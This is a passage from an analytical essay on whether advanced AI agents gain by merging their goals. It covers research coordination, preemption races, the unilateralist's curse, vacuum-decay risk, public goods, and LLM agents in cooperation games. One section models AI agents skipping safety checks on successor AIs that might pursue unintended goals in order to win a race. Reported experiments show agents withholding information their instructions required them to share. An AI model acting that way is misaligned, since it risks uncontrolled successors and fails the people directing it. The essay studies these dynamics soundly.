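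The agents in this team worked from a shared record of results and formed their own groups without a central planner. When Gao and colleagues turned off discussion but kept the record, the team still closed about a third of the gap between isolated agents and the full system in the language-model task.

Other experiments found gains from sharing without central control. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had 16 agents look for new findings in cancer data. Almost half of the findings from isolated agents overlapped substantially, while the best 25 from agents that could read and review each other's papers contained no duplicates. An expert rated the networked agents' findings as more novel and of higher quality. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), groups of agents that shared papers improved a model's accuracy on a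 math test by 13.7%, compared with 11.4% for agents that could consult only their own earlier work.

Sharing doesn't prevent all duplication, because a record of finished work doesn't show what another agent is about to do. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes and still duplicated two features within 13 minutes. One had announced its plan for the second feature, but the other had not reread the right note. A coordinator that assigns tasks can avoid this, though it may do worse in other ways. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of more than 25,000 runs, agents that took turns in a fixed order and chose their own roles did 14% better than a centrally coordinated team and 44% better than agents left entirely to themselves. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested a range of arrangements between central control and full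 independence and found none was best for every kind of task.

These results suggest that pooling information helps a good deal, while putting one agent in charge has mixed effects. Agents that keep separate goals might therefore get much of the gain from merging just by sharing their results. But rivals would have reason to lie to each other or withhold information, which the agents in these experiments did not.

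### Could a merged agent keep different ideas alive?

A merged agent won't hide results from itself, but all its parts might think alike. Teams made from copies of one model already have this problem. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents working together to train a model all chose the same main source of data within the first hour, and none of them tested it against an alternative. They looked at 43 of the 447 datasets available. Attempts to make the team more varied failed.

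Central coordination can narrow the search further. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a coordinator directing three workers with a team of specialists that discussed each change before testing it. The coordinated workers made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists made three. But the workers mostly adjusted one setting at a time and kept shrinking the same part of the model, while the specialists changed several parts together. More communication may not widen the search. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), agents that talked to each other still made less and less progress as their sessions grew longer, until the experimenters had them forget and start again.

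Agents that think alike also check each other's work badly. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious mistake 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they have exactly the same blind spots. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns of this problem among AI agents that share models and training data, and recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and model families.

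A merger combines goals and resources, but it doesn't have to make every researcher the same. The merged agent could keep the original agents' methods, or even copies of their minds, in separate research divisions. It could also hide each division's conclusions from the others until all had reached their own. MELD's theory gives one reason to keep the divisions separate. If all the agents learn from one pooled average of their experience, the estimate is less noisy, but they lose whatever each could have learned from its own part of the problem.

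In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a system they built in which about ten thousand AI researchers share a single pool of computing power, controlled by a human governor. Separate laboratories propose their own projects instead of having the governor assign them, because nobody knows in advance which questions will be productive. The system also includes researchers whose job is to try to refute others' results. When several laboratories that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim about training language models, they disagreed, and the governor offered funding for work to settle it. So one owner can support real disagreement, at least on this scale. Asaria and colleagues have not yet tested whether their system does better than a central planner or an unorganized group with the same computing power.

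### When there is little left to discover

Most of what merging adds to research may be temporary. The laws of physics limit how fast a probe can travel and how efficiently a computer can run. Once agents are close to those limits, they have little useful technology left to find. An agent working alone would take longer to get there, but it would end up with the same machines. The main exceptions are experiments that need more resources than any one agent has, and agents that value knowledge for its own sake, since there may always be more mathematics to discover.

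How much the agents lose from the delay depends on how heavily they discount the future. At 5% a year, getting everything ten years later loses about 39% of its value. Suppose instead that they care equally about all times, and that the resources within reach shrink by one part in five billion each year as the universe expands. A delay of a thousand years would then lose only about one part in five million of those resources. Patient agents would gain very little by avoiding the delay, even if merging made their research ten times as fast.

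A short delay can have permanent effects while agents are racing, because the one with better technology may claim resources that the other never gets back. Delay is also dangerous if the missing knowledge would protect everyone from some disaster. If the chance of destruction is 0.1% each year until somebody finds the remedy, waiting a thousand years would mean a 63% chance of destruction. Faster research could also make such a disaster happen sooner, if agents used new technology before they understood it.

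## What is gained by making irreversible decisions together?

Some actions are hard or impossible to undo. No one can call back a probe traveling at nearly the speed of light, and the makers of a powerful AI may be unable to switch it off. Before taking such a step, an agent often does better to wait and learn more, but separate agents may not wait long enough. Sometimes each knows it is too early but fears that another will go first, or one misjudges the danger and goes ahead while the rest hold back. A merged agent would have no rival to beat and could use everybody's information to decide.

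### What waiting is worth

Suppose an agent can spend 100 units of resources to develop a star system, and can't get them back. The system will turn out to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances, and the agent will find out which in a year. If it goes ahead now, its expected gain is 120 − 100 = 20. If it waits, it will go ahead only if the system is worth 180, which gives it an even chance of gaining 80. That is worth 40, or 36 after subtracting a tenth for the year's delay. Waiting is therefore worth 16 more than going ahead now, and this difference is the option value.

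The option value exists because the step is irreversible. If the agent could get its 100 units back after bad news, going ahead now would be worth 40 and the agent would have no reason to wait.

### Moving early for fear of a rival

Now suppose two agents, A and B, want the same system. Whoever develops it first keeps it. If both try at the same moment, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the loser spends nothing. The table shows what A and B can expect, in that order.

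| | B moves now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A moves now | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 20 | 18, 18 |

Each agent does better by moving now, whatever the other does. Together they expect 20, while a merged agent would wait and expect 36. The rivals lose the whole option value of waiting, even though both know it is too early to move and neither could take the system from the other afterwards.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied this kind of preemption among firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the first to adopt ends up no better off than the second. If going first were better, the second firm would try to adopt slightly earlier, and the two would keep choosing earlier dates until the advantage was gone. But when firms gain little by going first, both may wait for the later date that suits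 them best. In the example, if haste added 5 to the cost, moving now would be worth only 15. Neither of two agents would then want to move first, because waiting together is worth 18 to each. With three agents, waiting together would be worth only 12 to each, so one of them would move.

Bouis, Huisman and Kort calculated how the value of waiting changes with the number of rivals in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, firms can each pay 10 to enter a new market where demand rises and falls unpredictably. The table shows how high demand gets before the first firm enters, and the profit that firm then expects after subtracting the 10.

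| Number of firms | Demand when the first enters | Its expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 7.58 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.0002 |

A single rival causes nearly all the damage. The first firm waits slightly longer with three firms than with two, because the third firm hurries the second, which leaves the first less time alone in the market and so less reason to rush. If two of the three merged, the first entry would therefore come sooner, and only a merger of all three would restore the delay a single firm would choose. Some of the lost profit goes to customers, who pay lower prices when firms share a market, but agents racing for empty stars have no customers who would benefit in this way.

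The decline is more gradual when rivals don't know each other's costs. In Anderson, Friedman and Oprea's *Preemption Games* (2008), only the first investor gets anything, and each investor's cost *C* is equally likely to be anywhere in a known range up to *C*_max. With *n* rivals, an investor waits until the project's value *V* exceeds its own cost by about

$$V - C \approx \frac{C_{max} - C}{n+1}$$

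If costs range from 50 to 80, an investor with a cost of 50 will invest when the value reaches about 65 with one rival, 60 with two and 53 with nine. Alone, it would wait for 75 or 90, depending on how the value tends to move. Anderson and colleagues tested this on 72 people, who invested much earlier in groups of three than they did alone. Conditions that made waiting more worthwhile made people on their own hold out for more, but had no significant effect on people with rivals.

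Some option value can survive without agreement if rivals can respond to each other. In 2002 the economist Steven Grenadier analyzed firms that add capacity little by little, and found that competition removes most of the value of waiting. But his firms stick to their plans whatever the others do. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that once firms can react, any of them could invest early and take over the others' opportunities. They found an equilibrium in which waiting is worth nothing. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, found other equilibria in which each firm would respond to extra investment by investing more. That threat discourages everyone from rushing, so waiting keeps some of its value, though there is a limit to how much. The threat depends on each firm seeing what the other has built and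 on both investing in small steps, so it wouldn't restrain an agent that could take the whole prize with one secret launch.

### When the most optimistic agent decides

Agents can also act too soon when they have the same goals and nothing to gain by being first. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts if it thinks the step would do more good than harm. Such a group acts too often, because the member with the most favorable estimate decides for everyone. For instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The effect resembles an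 auction, where the winner may have paid more than every other bidder thought the item was worth (Armstrong, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, 2016).

If the true value of the step is *V*, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an agent's error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* agents wrongly goes ahead with a harmful step is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

If a step's true value is −1 and each agent's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will think the step is good 16% of the time. If five agents judge independently, at least one of them will think so 58% of the time. If the five average their estimates, the standard deviation falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and they will think the step is good only about 1% of the time.

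Giving each of the five a veto causes the opposite problem, because one pessimist can then block a step that would have helped everybody. The table compares five decision rules on a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

| Rule for five agents | Harmful step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
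| Average the estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any one may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A merged agent benefits from averaging only if it keeps several independent judgments. Shared blind spots make averaging less useful, as they do in research. If half the variance of each agent's error comes from a source they all share, averaging five estimates still leaves a 10% chance of taking the harmful step.

Agents that understand the unilateralist's curse can reduce it without talking to each other. Each should estimate the step's value on the assumption that all the others have considered it and decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two agents should require at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1. With that higher standard, the chance that one of four agents takes the harmful step drops from 50% to 9%, and they still take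 the good step 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because rational agents allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that humans could do these calculations in practice. Advanced AIs probably could, but they would also need to know roughly how many others could act and what standards they use.

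*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that discouraging such people might have made history worse. They suggested that past scholars were often too deferential to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance. That defense wouldn't apply to agents with no habit of deference. It is also weaker for actions that could destroy everything, because many earlier successes can't make up for one such failure.

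### Launching probes before settling their instructions

Agents that settle space have to decide what their probes should do on arrival, and they lose very little by waiting to decide. At the rate of loss assumed earlier, one part in five billion a year, a patient agent could wait 50 million years to use its resources 1% better.

A rival changes this, but perhaps less than one would expect. Sandberg calculated how long an agent can delay a launch and still arrive sooner because its probe will be faster. If the target is at distance *L* and waiting raises the speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂, a delay *d* pays for itself as long as

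$$d < L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right)$$

If a probe is travelling a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, going faster by one billionth of that speed saves about a year, so it can launch up to a year later and still arrive no later. Going from 0.99 to 0.991 of the speed of light would justify a wait of about a million years. For a star ten light-years away, that same increase from 0.99 to 0.991 would justify a wait of less than four days.

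While probes are still improving, an agent that launches first towards distant galaxies gains very little, since a later probe can overtake its own. Agents can use the time to work on the probes' instructions. A bad launch isn't fully irreversible either, because a better probe may still arrive first. Once probes have reached their maximum speed, later ones can't overtake earlier ones. An agent that thinks for another year then arrives a year later, and a rival that didn't wait may have claimed the target. Preemption is therefore most dangerous when the targets are nearby stars or the agents have mature technology.

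Waiting for technology to mature also favors the richer group, so a poorer one may still prefer to launch early. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt added that a race to launch would make it harder to have safeguards in place everywhere before the probes spread.

Strong defenses don't help here, because they protect whoever arrives first. But if each agent sends its own probes with its own instructions, a mistake mostly wastes that agent's share. Rivals have no reason to stop that agent unless its probes could harm everyone.

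### Building successors before vetting them

The same pressure applies to building more capable AIs. Two agents each plan to build a successor that will claim unowned resources worth 100 in total, and whoever finishes first will get 70 of that. A successor built now has a 10% chance of pursuing goals its maker didn't intend, in which case the maker gets nothing. Another year of checks would cut that chance to 1%. If both agents run the checks, each can expect 49.5. If only one skips them, it can expect 63 and the other 29.7. So both skip them, and each can expect 45.

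A merged agent would run the checks and expect 99 units, so the rivals lose about 9% of what was available. They don't need a large incentive to skip the checks. In the example, an agent will skip them if finishing first would get it more than 55 of the 100 units.

The race is worse if one side doesn't mind the risk. Carlsmith pointed out that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the resources that others use to keep their values from drifting. Less reflective agents may also get ahead while making mistakes they would regret on reflection. A careful agent can't do the same without giving up what it is trying to protect.

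Defense dominance helps more here than it does in the launch of probes. An agent with secure holdings can take as long as it likes to build a successor that will only manage those holdings, provided its defenses will also hold against a rival's more capable successor. Strong defenses should also stop a successor that goes wrong from taking over other agents' property, so the most optimistic builder would ruin mainly itself. Agents might even wait too long, each hoping to learn from another's first attempt. The remaining pressure to hurry comes from unclaimed resources and doubts about whether the defenses will hold.

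### Destroying everything by accident

No defense would work against vacuum decay, the possible collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. *Vacuum Decay*, a survey of experts, explains that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and alter the effective laws of physics. An agent couldn't see the collapse coming, so it would have no time to escape.

Nobody knows whether an agent could cause this. *Destroying the universe* gives about a 90% chance that empty space could decay in this way, and about a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilization could trigger the decay on purpose. Doing so with only the resources of the solar system looks very unlikely. But the paper concludes that if it can be done, letting everyone settle space without controls would be unwise, because any one advanced civilization could destroy most of what everyone else might have had.

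An agent that owns part of the universe has no reason to do this deliberately, since it would destroy itself too. Defense dominance can still hold, but only in the sense that an attacker would lose more than it gained, because the victims would have no protection. An agent that wants destruction for its own sake might attack anyway, and one with little to lose might threaten to attack to extort concessions. Preventing either is conflict avoidance, so a fair test of the argument against merging should leave these gains out. Accidents and misjudgments are different, because they can happen among agents that don't want to harm anyone.

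Suppose everything the agents own is worth a million units, and a physics experiment would gain one unit. The experiment is worth the risk to the group only if the chance of vacuum decay is below one in a million. The actual chance is one in 100,000, ten times too high. The agents' estimates of it have errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. As in the earlier example, the true risk is therefore one standard deviation above the acceptable limit. If five agents apply the group's standard but each relies on its own estimate, there is again a 58% chance that at least one runs the experiment. If they pool their estimates, the chance falls to about 1%.

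Pooling works because these agents all count the whole loss. If the million units instead belonged to 100 equal agents that each cared only about their own 10,000, each would accept any risk below one in 10,000 to gain one unit. An agent would therefore run the experiment even if it knew the risk was one in 100,000, and sharing better information would only remove its doubts. The others would need to stop it, or it would have to care about what they stand to lose.

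Small risks also build up over time. If a thousand agents each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of triggering the decay, the chance that it happens within a million years is 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single agent. Merging lowers the risk only if it reduces the number of places where something can go wrong, so a merged agent that left every colony free to run its own experiments would gain little.

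How well a treaty would work also depends on how large the dangerous equipment has to be. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* proposes a treaty among civilizations to address the danger from a particle collider that reaches the Planck energy, where physicists expect to need a quantum theory of gravity. With existing technology, the collider would have to be 10,000 light-years long, though new kinds of accelerator might make it much shorter. A treaty could work well against a machine visible for thousands of light-years around, but it would be much harder to enforce if the machine could fit inside an asteroid.

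### Information, vetoes and shared goals

Agents that want the same thing and differ only in their estimates need to share information or at least accept a vote. Merging their goals would add nothing, because the goals are already the same. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists worried about the risks of recombinant DNA, a way of joining genes from different organisms. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the microbiologists agreed to pause the work until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing. The scientists remained separate and mostly kept their own aims.

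Sharing information doesn't stop a race, since both racers may already know that they are moving too early. A veto over every launch could hold them back, but an agent that benefited from delay could use it to block launches forever or to demand a larger share. The racers need shares that don't depend on who arrives first. If A and B agree in advance to split the star system and can trust each other to keep the agreement, each can expect 18, the same as half of the merged agent's 36.

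A veto works better for experiments that risk vacuum decay. If each of five agents had a veto, they would miss many good experiments, but missing one is a very small loss compared with losing a universe. The difficulty is enforcement, because agents with the right to block a dangerous experiment still have to find out about it and be able to prevent it. They could share the work of monitoring.

Vetoing a decision may be impossible over long distances. By the time anyone hears what a colony a billion light-years away has done, the damage is already on its way, so the colony itself has to be unwilling to take the risk. This is the strongest reason irreversible decisions give for merging goals, because a colony that cared about everyone's losses would also avoid dangers that nobody had foreseen at launch.

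Even so, separate agents could get part of this protection by building the same prohibition into all their probes and inspecting each other's probes before launch. The colonies could otherwise pursue different goals. A prohibition covers only the dangers its designers thought of, but a merger is also hard to undo if its designers made a mistake.

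## Which public goods would separate agents fail to supply?

If some experiments could trigger vacuum decay, somebody has to watch for them. This watching is a public good because it protects every agent, including those that don't help fund it. Each agent would like the others to do it, and if they all wait for one another, nobody does enough. Economists call this free-riding. Among people, the usual remedy is a government that collects taxes. In *Public goods and government action*, Anomaly notes wide agreement that supplying public goods is a core function of government when markets can't do it efficiently. Separate agents have no government, so the supply depends on what each would fund by itself.

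### The rule for how much to supply

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a group should supply. Suppose another small unit costs *c*, and let *b*ᵢ be the most that agent *i* would give up to have it. If these amounts add up to more than *c*, the agents can buy the unit, each pay slightly less than it is worth to them, and all be better off. If the amounts add up to less than *c*, all the agents can gain by supplying one unit fewer and sharing the saving. They run out of such improvements only when

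$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n = c$$

This is Samuelson's condition. An agent acting alone ignores what the good is worth to the others, so it stops contributing when its own *b*ᵢ equals *c*.

Suppose each of ten agents values *G* units of the good at ln *G*, measured in resources, and each unit takes one unit of resources to produce. One more unit of the good is then worth 1/*G* to each agent. An agent acting alone will contribute more only while 1/*G* is above 1, so the ten agents supply one unit between them, however they divide the contributions. A merged agent that weights them equally counts the benefit ten times, so it adds units until 10/*G* = 1, and supplies ten.

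If the agents merge and payments are equal, the net value for each agent's goals is ln 10 − 1, or about 1.3. Apart, it would be −0.1, because a single unit is worth ln 1 = 0 and each agent pays a tenth of the unit's cost. The gain from merging is therefore 1.4 per agent, compared with 0.19 for two agents and 3.6 for a hundred. These figures assume that each additional agent has as much at stake as the others. If the same territory has more owners, each has less at stake and they supply less when separate. Twenty owners with the same combined stake as the original ten would supply only half a unit.

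An agent may still prefer to stay out of the merger. If nine of the ten merge, they supply nine units, and the tenth gets ln 9, about 2.2, without contributing anything. It would get 1.3 if it joined.

Unequal stakes can remove most of the shortfall. In the table, the ten agents' combined stake stays at 10 ln *G*, but one agent's share of it grows.

| Largest agent's stake | Stake of each of the other nine | Units supplied apart | Units supplied merged | Total gain from merging |
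|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × ln *G* | 1 × ln *G* | 1 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 5.5 × ln *G* | 0.5 × ln *G* | 5.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 9.1 × ln *G* | 0.1 × ln *G* | 9.1 | 10 | 0.04 |

The largest agent in the last row pays for 9.1 units alone, because it gets most of the benefit. The other nine pay nothing.

This works only if the large agent can't protect itself alone with fewer resources. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026), people played a game in which they could contribute to a public solution to a shared problem or buy a private one. Players who started with more adopted the private solution almost twice as often as poorer players, and gave proportionally less to the public one. The poorer players often ended up with no protection. Strong defenses are also a private solution, so a large agent that has them may see little reason to contribute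 to security that would also protect its neighbors.

### Which benefits can an agent withhold?

If a supplier can exclude agents that don't pay, it can sell the good rather than rely on contributions. Astronomical data is a good candidate. Suppose a survey of distant galaxies costs 30 and is worth 5 to each of ten agents. None of them would do the survey just for its own use, but one could do it, keep the data secret and sell copies to the other nine for 4 each. Buyers might leak the data, as with other research, and a high price could exclude some agents even though supplying them would cost nothing. Even so, separate agents would probably have decent maps of the sky.

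Common standards, such as a format for messages between colonies, are even easier for separate agents to supply. An agent that designs a standard could withhold it but has little reason to, since a standard becomes more useful as more agents adopt it. Agents might argue over which standard to use or who should pay for the design, but once most have settled on one, the rest do better by following it.

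Current AI systems are already fairly good at coordinating. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, randomly paired members of a group of 24 agents and had each propose one of ten names. The groups reliably formed conventions. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of the eight models tested, but the groups still agreed. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Their coordination scores were all between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

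Watching for catastrophic accidents is harder to sell. An agent might be able to sell warnings about slower dangers, such as a failed experiment that sends debris towards a neighbor, but a warning wouldn't help anyone escape vacuum decay. The watcher has to prevent that accident, which protects everyone within reach, including those that refused to pay.

Containing a locust-like expander is only partly a public good. If defense dominates, each agent can protect its own stars. But stopping the expander early also saves unclaimed stars, and the agent that stops it can't reserve all of those for itself. Suppose containment takes 20 units of resources and would save each of ten neighbors 5 units in future claims. Together they would lose 50 by doing nothing, yet none of them would spend 20 to save 5. If one neighbor stood to lose 25, it would contain the expander alone.

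Containment may also be all or nothing, since a blockade with a gap might be no better than no blockade. Free-riding is then riskier, because one refusal can ruin the whole effort. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) analyzes a game with this feature. Six players have 40 units each and need to put a total of 120 into a pool. If they fall short, then with probability *p* a catastrophe destroys everything they kept.

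Suppose the other five players have each paid 20, their equal share. The sixth keeps 20 if it pays and can expect 40(1 − *p*) if it refuses, so it will pay without any agreement when *p* is above one half. But if the others pay nothing, it can't reach the target alone, so it will refuse too. With *p* at 0.9, the players end up with 20 each if they all expect the others to pay, and with an average of 4 each if they all expect refusal. Merging would gain them nothing in the first case and 16 each in the second.

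### Distant outcomes that several agents care about

An agent can care about what happens far outside its territory. Suppose ten agents face no threats to their territory and have different projects, but all want to prevent suffering on distant worlds. If one of them spends resources to prevent some of it, the other nine also get what they wanted. Each therefore spends too little on preventing it.

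Christiano called goods like this moral public goods. *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants, in which a noble's income is 10,000 times a peasant's. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about a given peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to him, so he keeps it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which is worth ten dollars to each noble, so the nobles would all vote for the tax. They would want it to rise until their total income equaled the peasants' total income, which in this example means taking about 45% of what the nobles earn.

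The research organization Forethought, in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), applied the argument to the use of distant galaxies. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy used for their own private purposes a thousand times as much as one used for something they all care about, such as flourishing civilizations. Acting separately, they all choose their private purposes. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as valuable, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

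In general, let a unit spent on the shared goal be worth a fraction *m* of a unit spent on an agent's own projects. If *n* equal agents switch all their spending to the shared goal, the value each gets changes by a factor of *nm*, so they gain by switching if *nm* is above 1. A merged agent would apply the same test, since its utility function counts the shared goal once for every member. If *m* is one thousandth, a million agents should switch but ten shouldn't, whether or not they merge. So if only a handful of AIs survive as separate powers, merging will lead them to fund the shared goals they care about strongly, but may not lead them to fund those they barely care about.

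The change is less abrupt if returns diminish. Suppose each agent's utility is

$$U_i = \sqrt{x_i} + \sqrt{g}$$

where *x*ᵢ is what it spends on its own projects and *g* is what all the agents together spend on the shared goal. Using Forethought's formulas, ten separate agents with equal resources would put 9% of their total into the shared goal. A merged agent would put in 91%, which raises each original agent's utility by 74%. If one of the ten had instead conquered the others and kept only its own goals, it would put in 50%. For some other preferences, Forethought found that the conqueror would spend more on the shared goal than the coordinated group. And some agents might behave like people who give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however far the money goes. Coordination wouldn't increase their spending.

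The gain vanishes when goals don't overlap. Every *b* in Samuelson's condition except one is then zero, which leaves *b*ᵢ = *c*, the rule agent *i* already followed by itself. There is also no gain if the agents want exactly the same thing and each already spends all it has on it. The gain is largest when agents share a goal but also have private projects that compete with it for resources.

Goals can also oppose each other. Suppose A would give up 2 units of resources for each world that someone fills with new life, B would give up 1.5 to prevent it, and filling a world takes 1. A will fill the worlds, gaining 1 from each while B loses 1.5. A merged agent that weighted both goals equally would leave the worlds empty, because the combined benefit of 0.5 is less than the 1 unit needed to fill each world. This saves 0.5 per world, but A would accept the merger only if it got something in return.

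Agents that reason alike might fund shared goals without merging or even making a deal. Forethought describes an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds, which concerns agents too far apart to communicate. If an agent's decision is good evidence of what many similar agents will decide, it should expect each of them to give as much to the shared goal as it does. Free-riding no longer looks attractive, because the agent would have to expect the others to free-ride too. The same reasoning could apply to neighbors, but only if they accept this way of making decisions and their choices are closely linked.

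### AI agents in public-goods games

Experiments with language models offer some evidence of how AI agents behave when their interests conflict in this way. An influential early one was GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) described in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month they could talk, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to that limit. Two other versions used a pasture and a polluted river. Most of the fifteen models never made the resource last the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs, but that fell to 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined four established agents.

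Piatti and colleagues thought that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. This suggested that better reasoning would help, but a public-goods game the next year suggested the opposite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The agents could put tokens into a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members divided it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in. The agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

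Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, gave 18.71 tokens on average, about as many as people gave in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.39. Every reasoning model gave less than every ordinary one, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run for two of the models.

Later work suggests that agents' goals affect cooperation more than reasoning does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hadn't told their agents what to aim for. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including a public-goods game. The newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning, and the six models on average achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Letting them sign binding contracts raised this to 80%. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based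 Models* (2026) also reports that contributions stayed near zero when agents were told to maximize final earnings. Affonso's results show no steady trend with capability either, since cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's.

When models do cooperate, it may be out of habit. Huynh and colleagues ran their catastrophe game with five models from 2025 and 2026. Four contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and doing so could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid better but hardly changed what they did. Bin Tareaf found that merely listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An agent that consistently pursued its goals wouldn't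 be so generous at zero risk or so sensitive to the order of a list, so these models' cooperation is weak evidence of how much a far more capable agent would contribute.

The effect of group size is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the incentives. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for either selfish or public-spirited users, and the simulated users then copied whoever was doing better. In a public-goods game, the population ended up with 65% of the possible range of welfare when it played in groups of four, and 4% when it played in groups of 64. The game doubled contributions before dividing them among the group, so a contributor got back half of what it gave in the small groups and about 3% in the large ones.

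Some of the other failures seem like ones better agents would avoid without merging. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model, which couldn't communicate, draw on a shared energy reserve that slowly refilled. When demand was 20% above the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill, three families of models drained it and had less energy later. A planner acting for the whole group would have preserved the reserve, so merging would have saved these agents a lot of energy. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents looking after only their own supply would also have preserved it if they had given enough weight to the future.

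*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports another failure to cooperate that self-interest can't explain. Ten agents needed information from each other to complete tasks. They lost nothing by sharing it, and their instructions were to maximize the group's revenue. Teams of o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as a perfect team would, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the experimenters made the o3 agents answer every request, the teams' score rose to 95%, so the problem was mostly withheld information. Agents that reliably pursued the goal they were given would have shared the information.

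Scarcity creates conflict even among competent agents. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted without anyone starving in 75% of runs with lawmaking and 52.5% without it, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five, the success rate was only 2.5% with lawmaking and zero without it. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but passed just 1.6% of the laws whose preview named the victim. The success rate rose to 15% when one agent could enact laws without a vote, and to 27.5% when the group started with a shared treasury of 100 units. All five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs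 with the treasury.

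## Could agreements capture these gains, and what would merging cost?

Agents that can merge should also be able to sign contracts. They could divide unclaimed space by treaty, share research, ban dangerous experiments and pay for common protection while keeping their own goals. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people could bargain and enforce agreements without effort, they would agree to end any waste, regardless of who legally owned what. If agents could do this, merging would add nothing, so the case for it depends on how badly real agreements work.

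Let *G* be what perfect coordination would gain compared with none. Suppose agreements capture a fraction *q* of *G* and use up *t* in bargaining and enforcement, while a merger captures all of *G* but has costs of its own, *m*. Merging does better if

$$(1-q)G + t > m$$

If *G* is 100 and agreements capture 90% of it at a cost of 3, merging is worthwhile only if it costs less than 13. If no agreement were possible, merging would be worthwhile at any cost below 100.

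### Trade or merge

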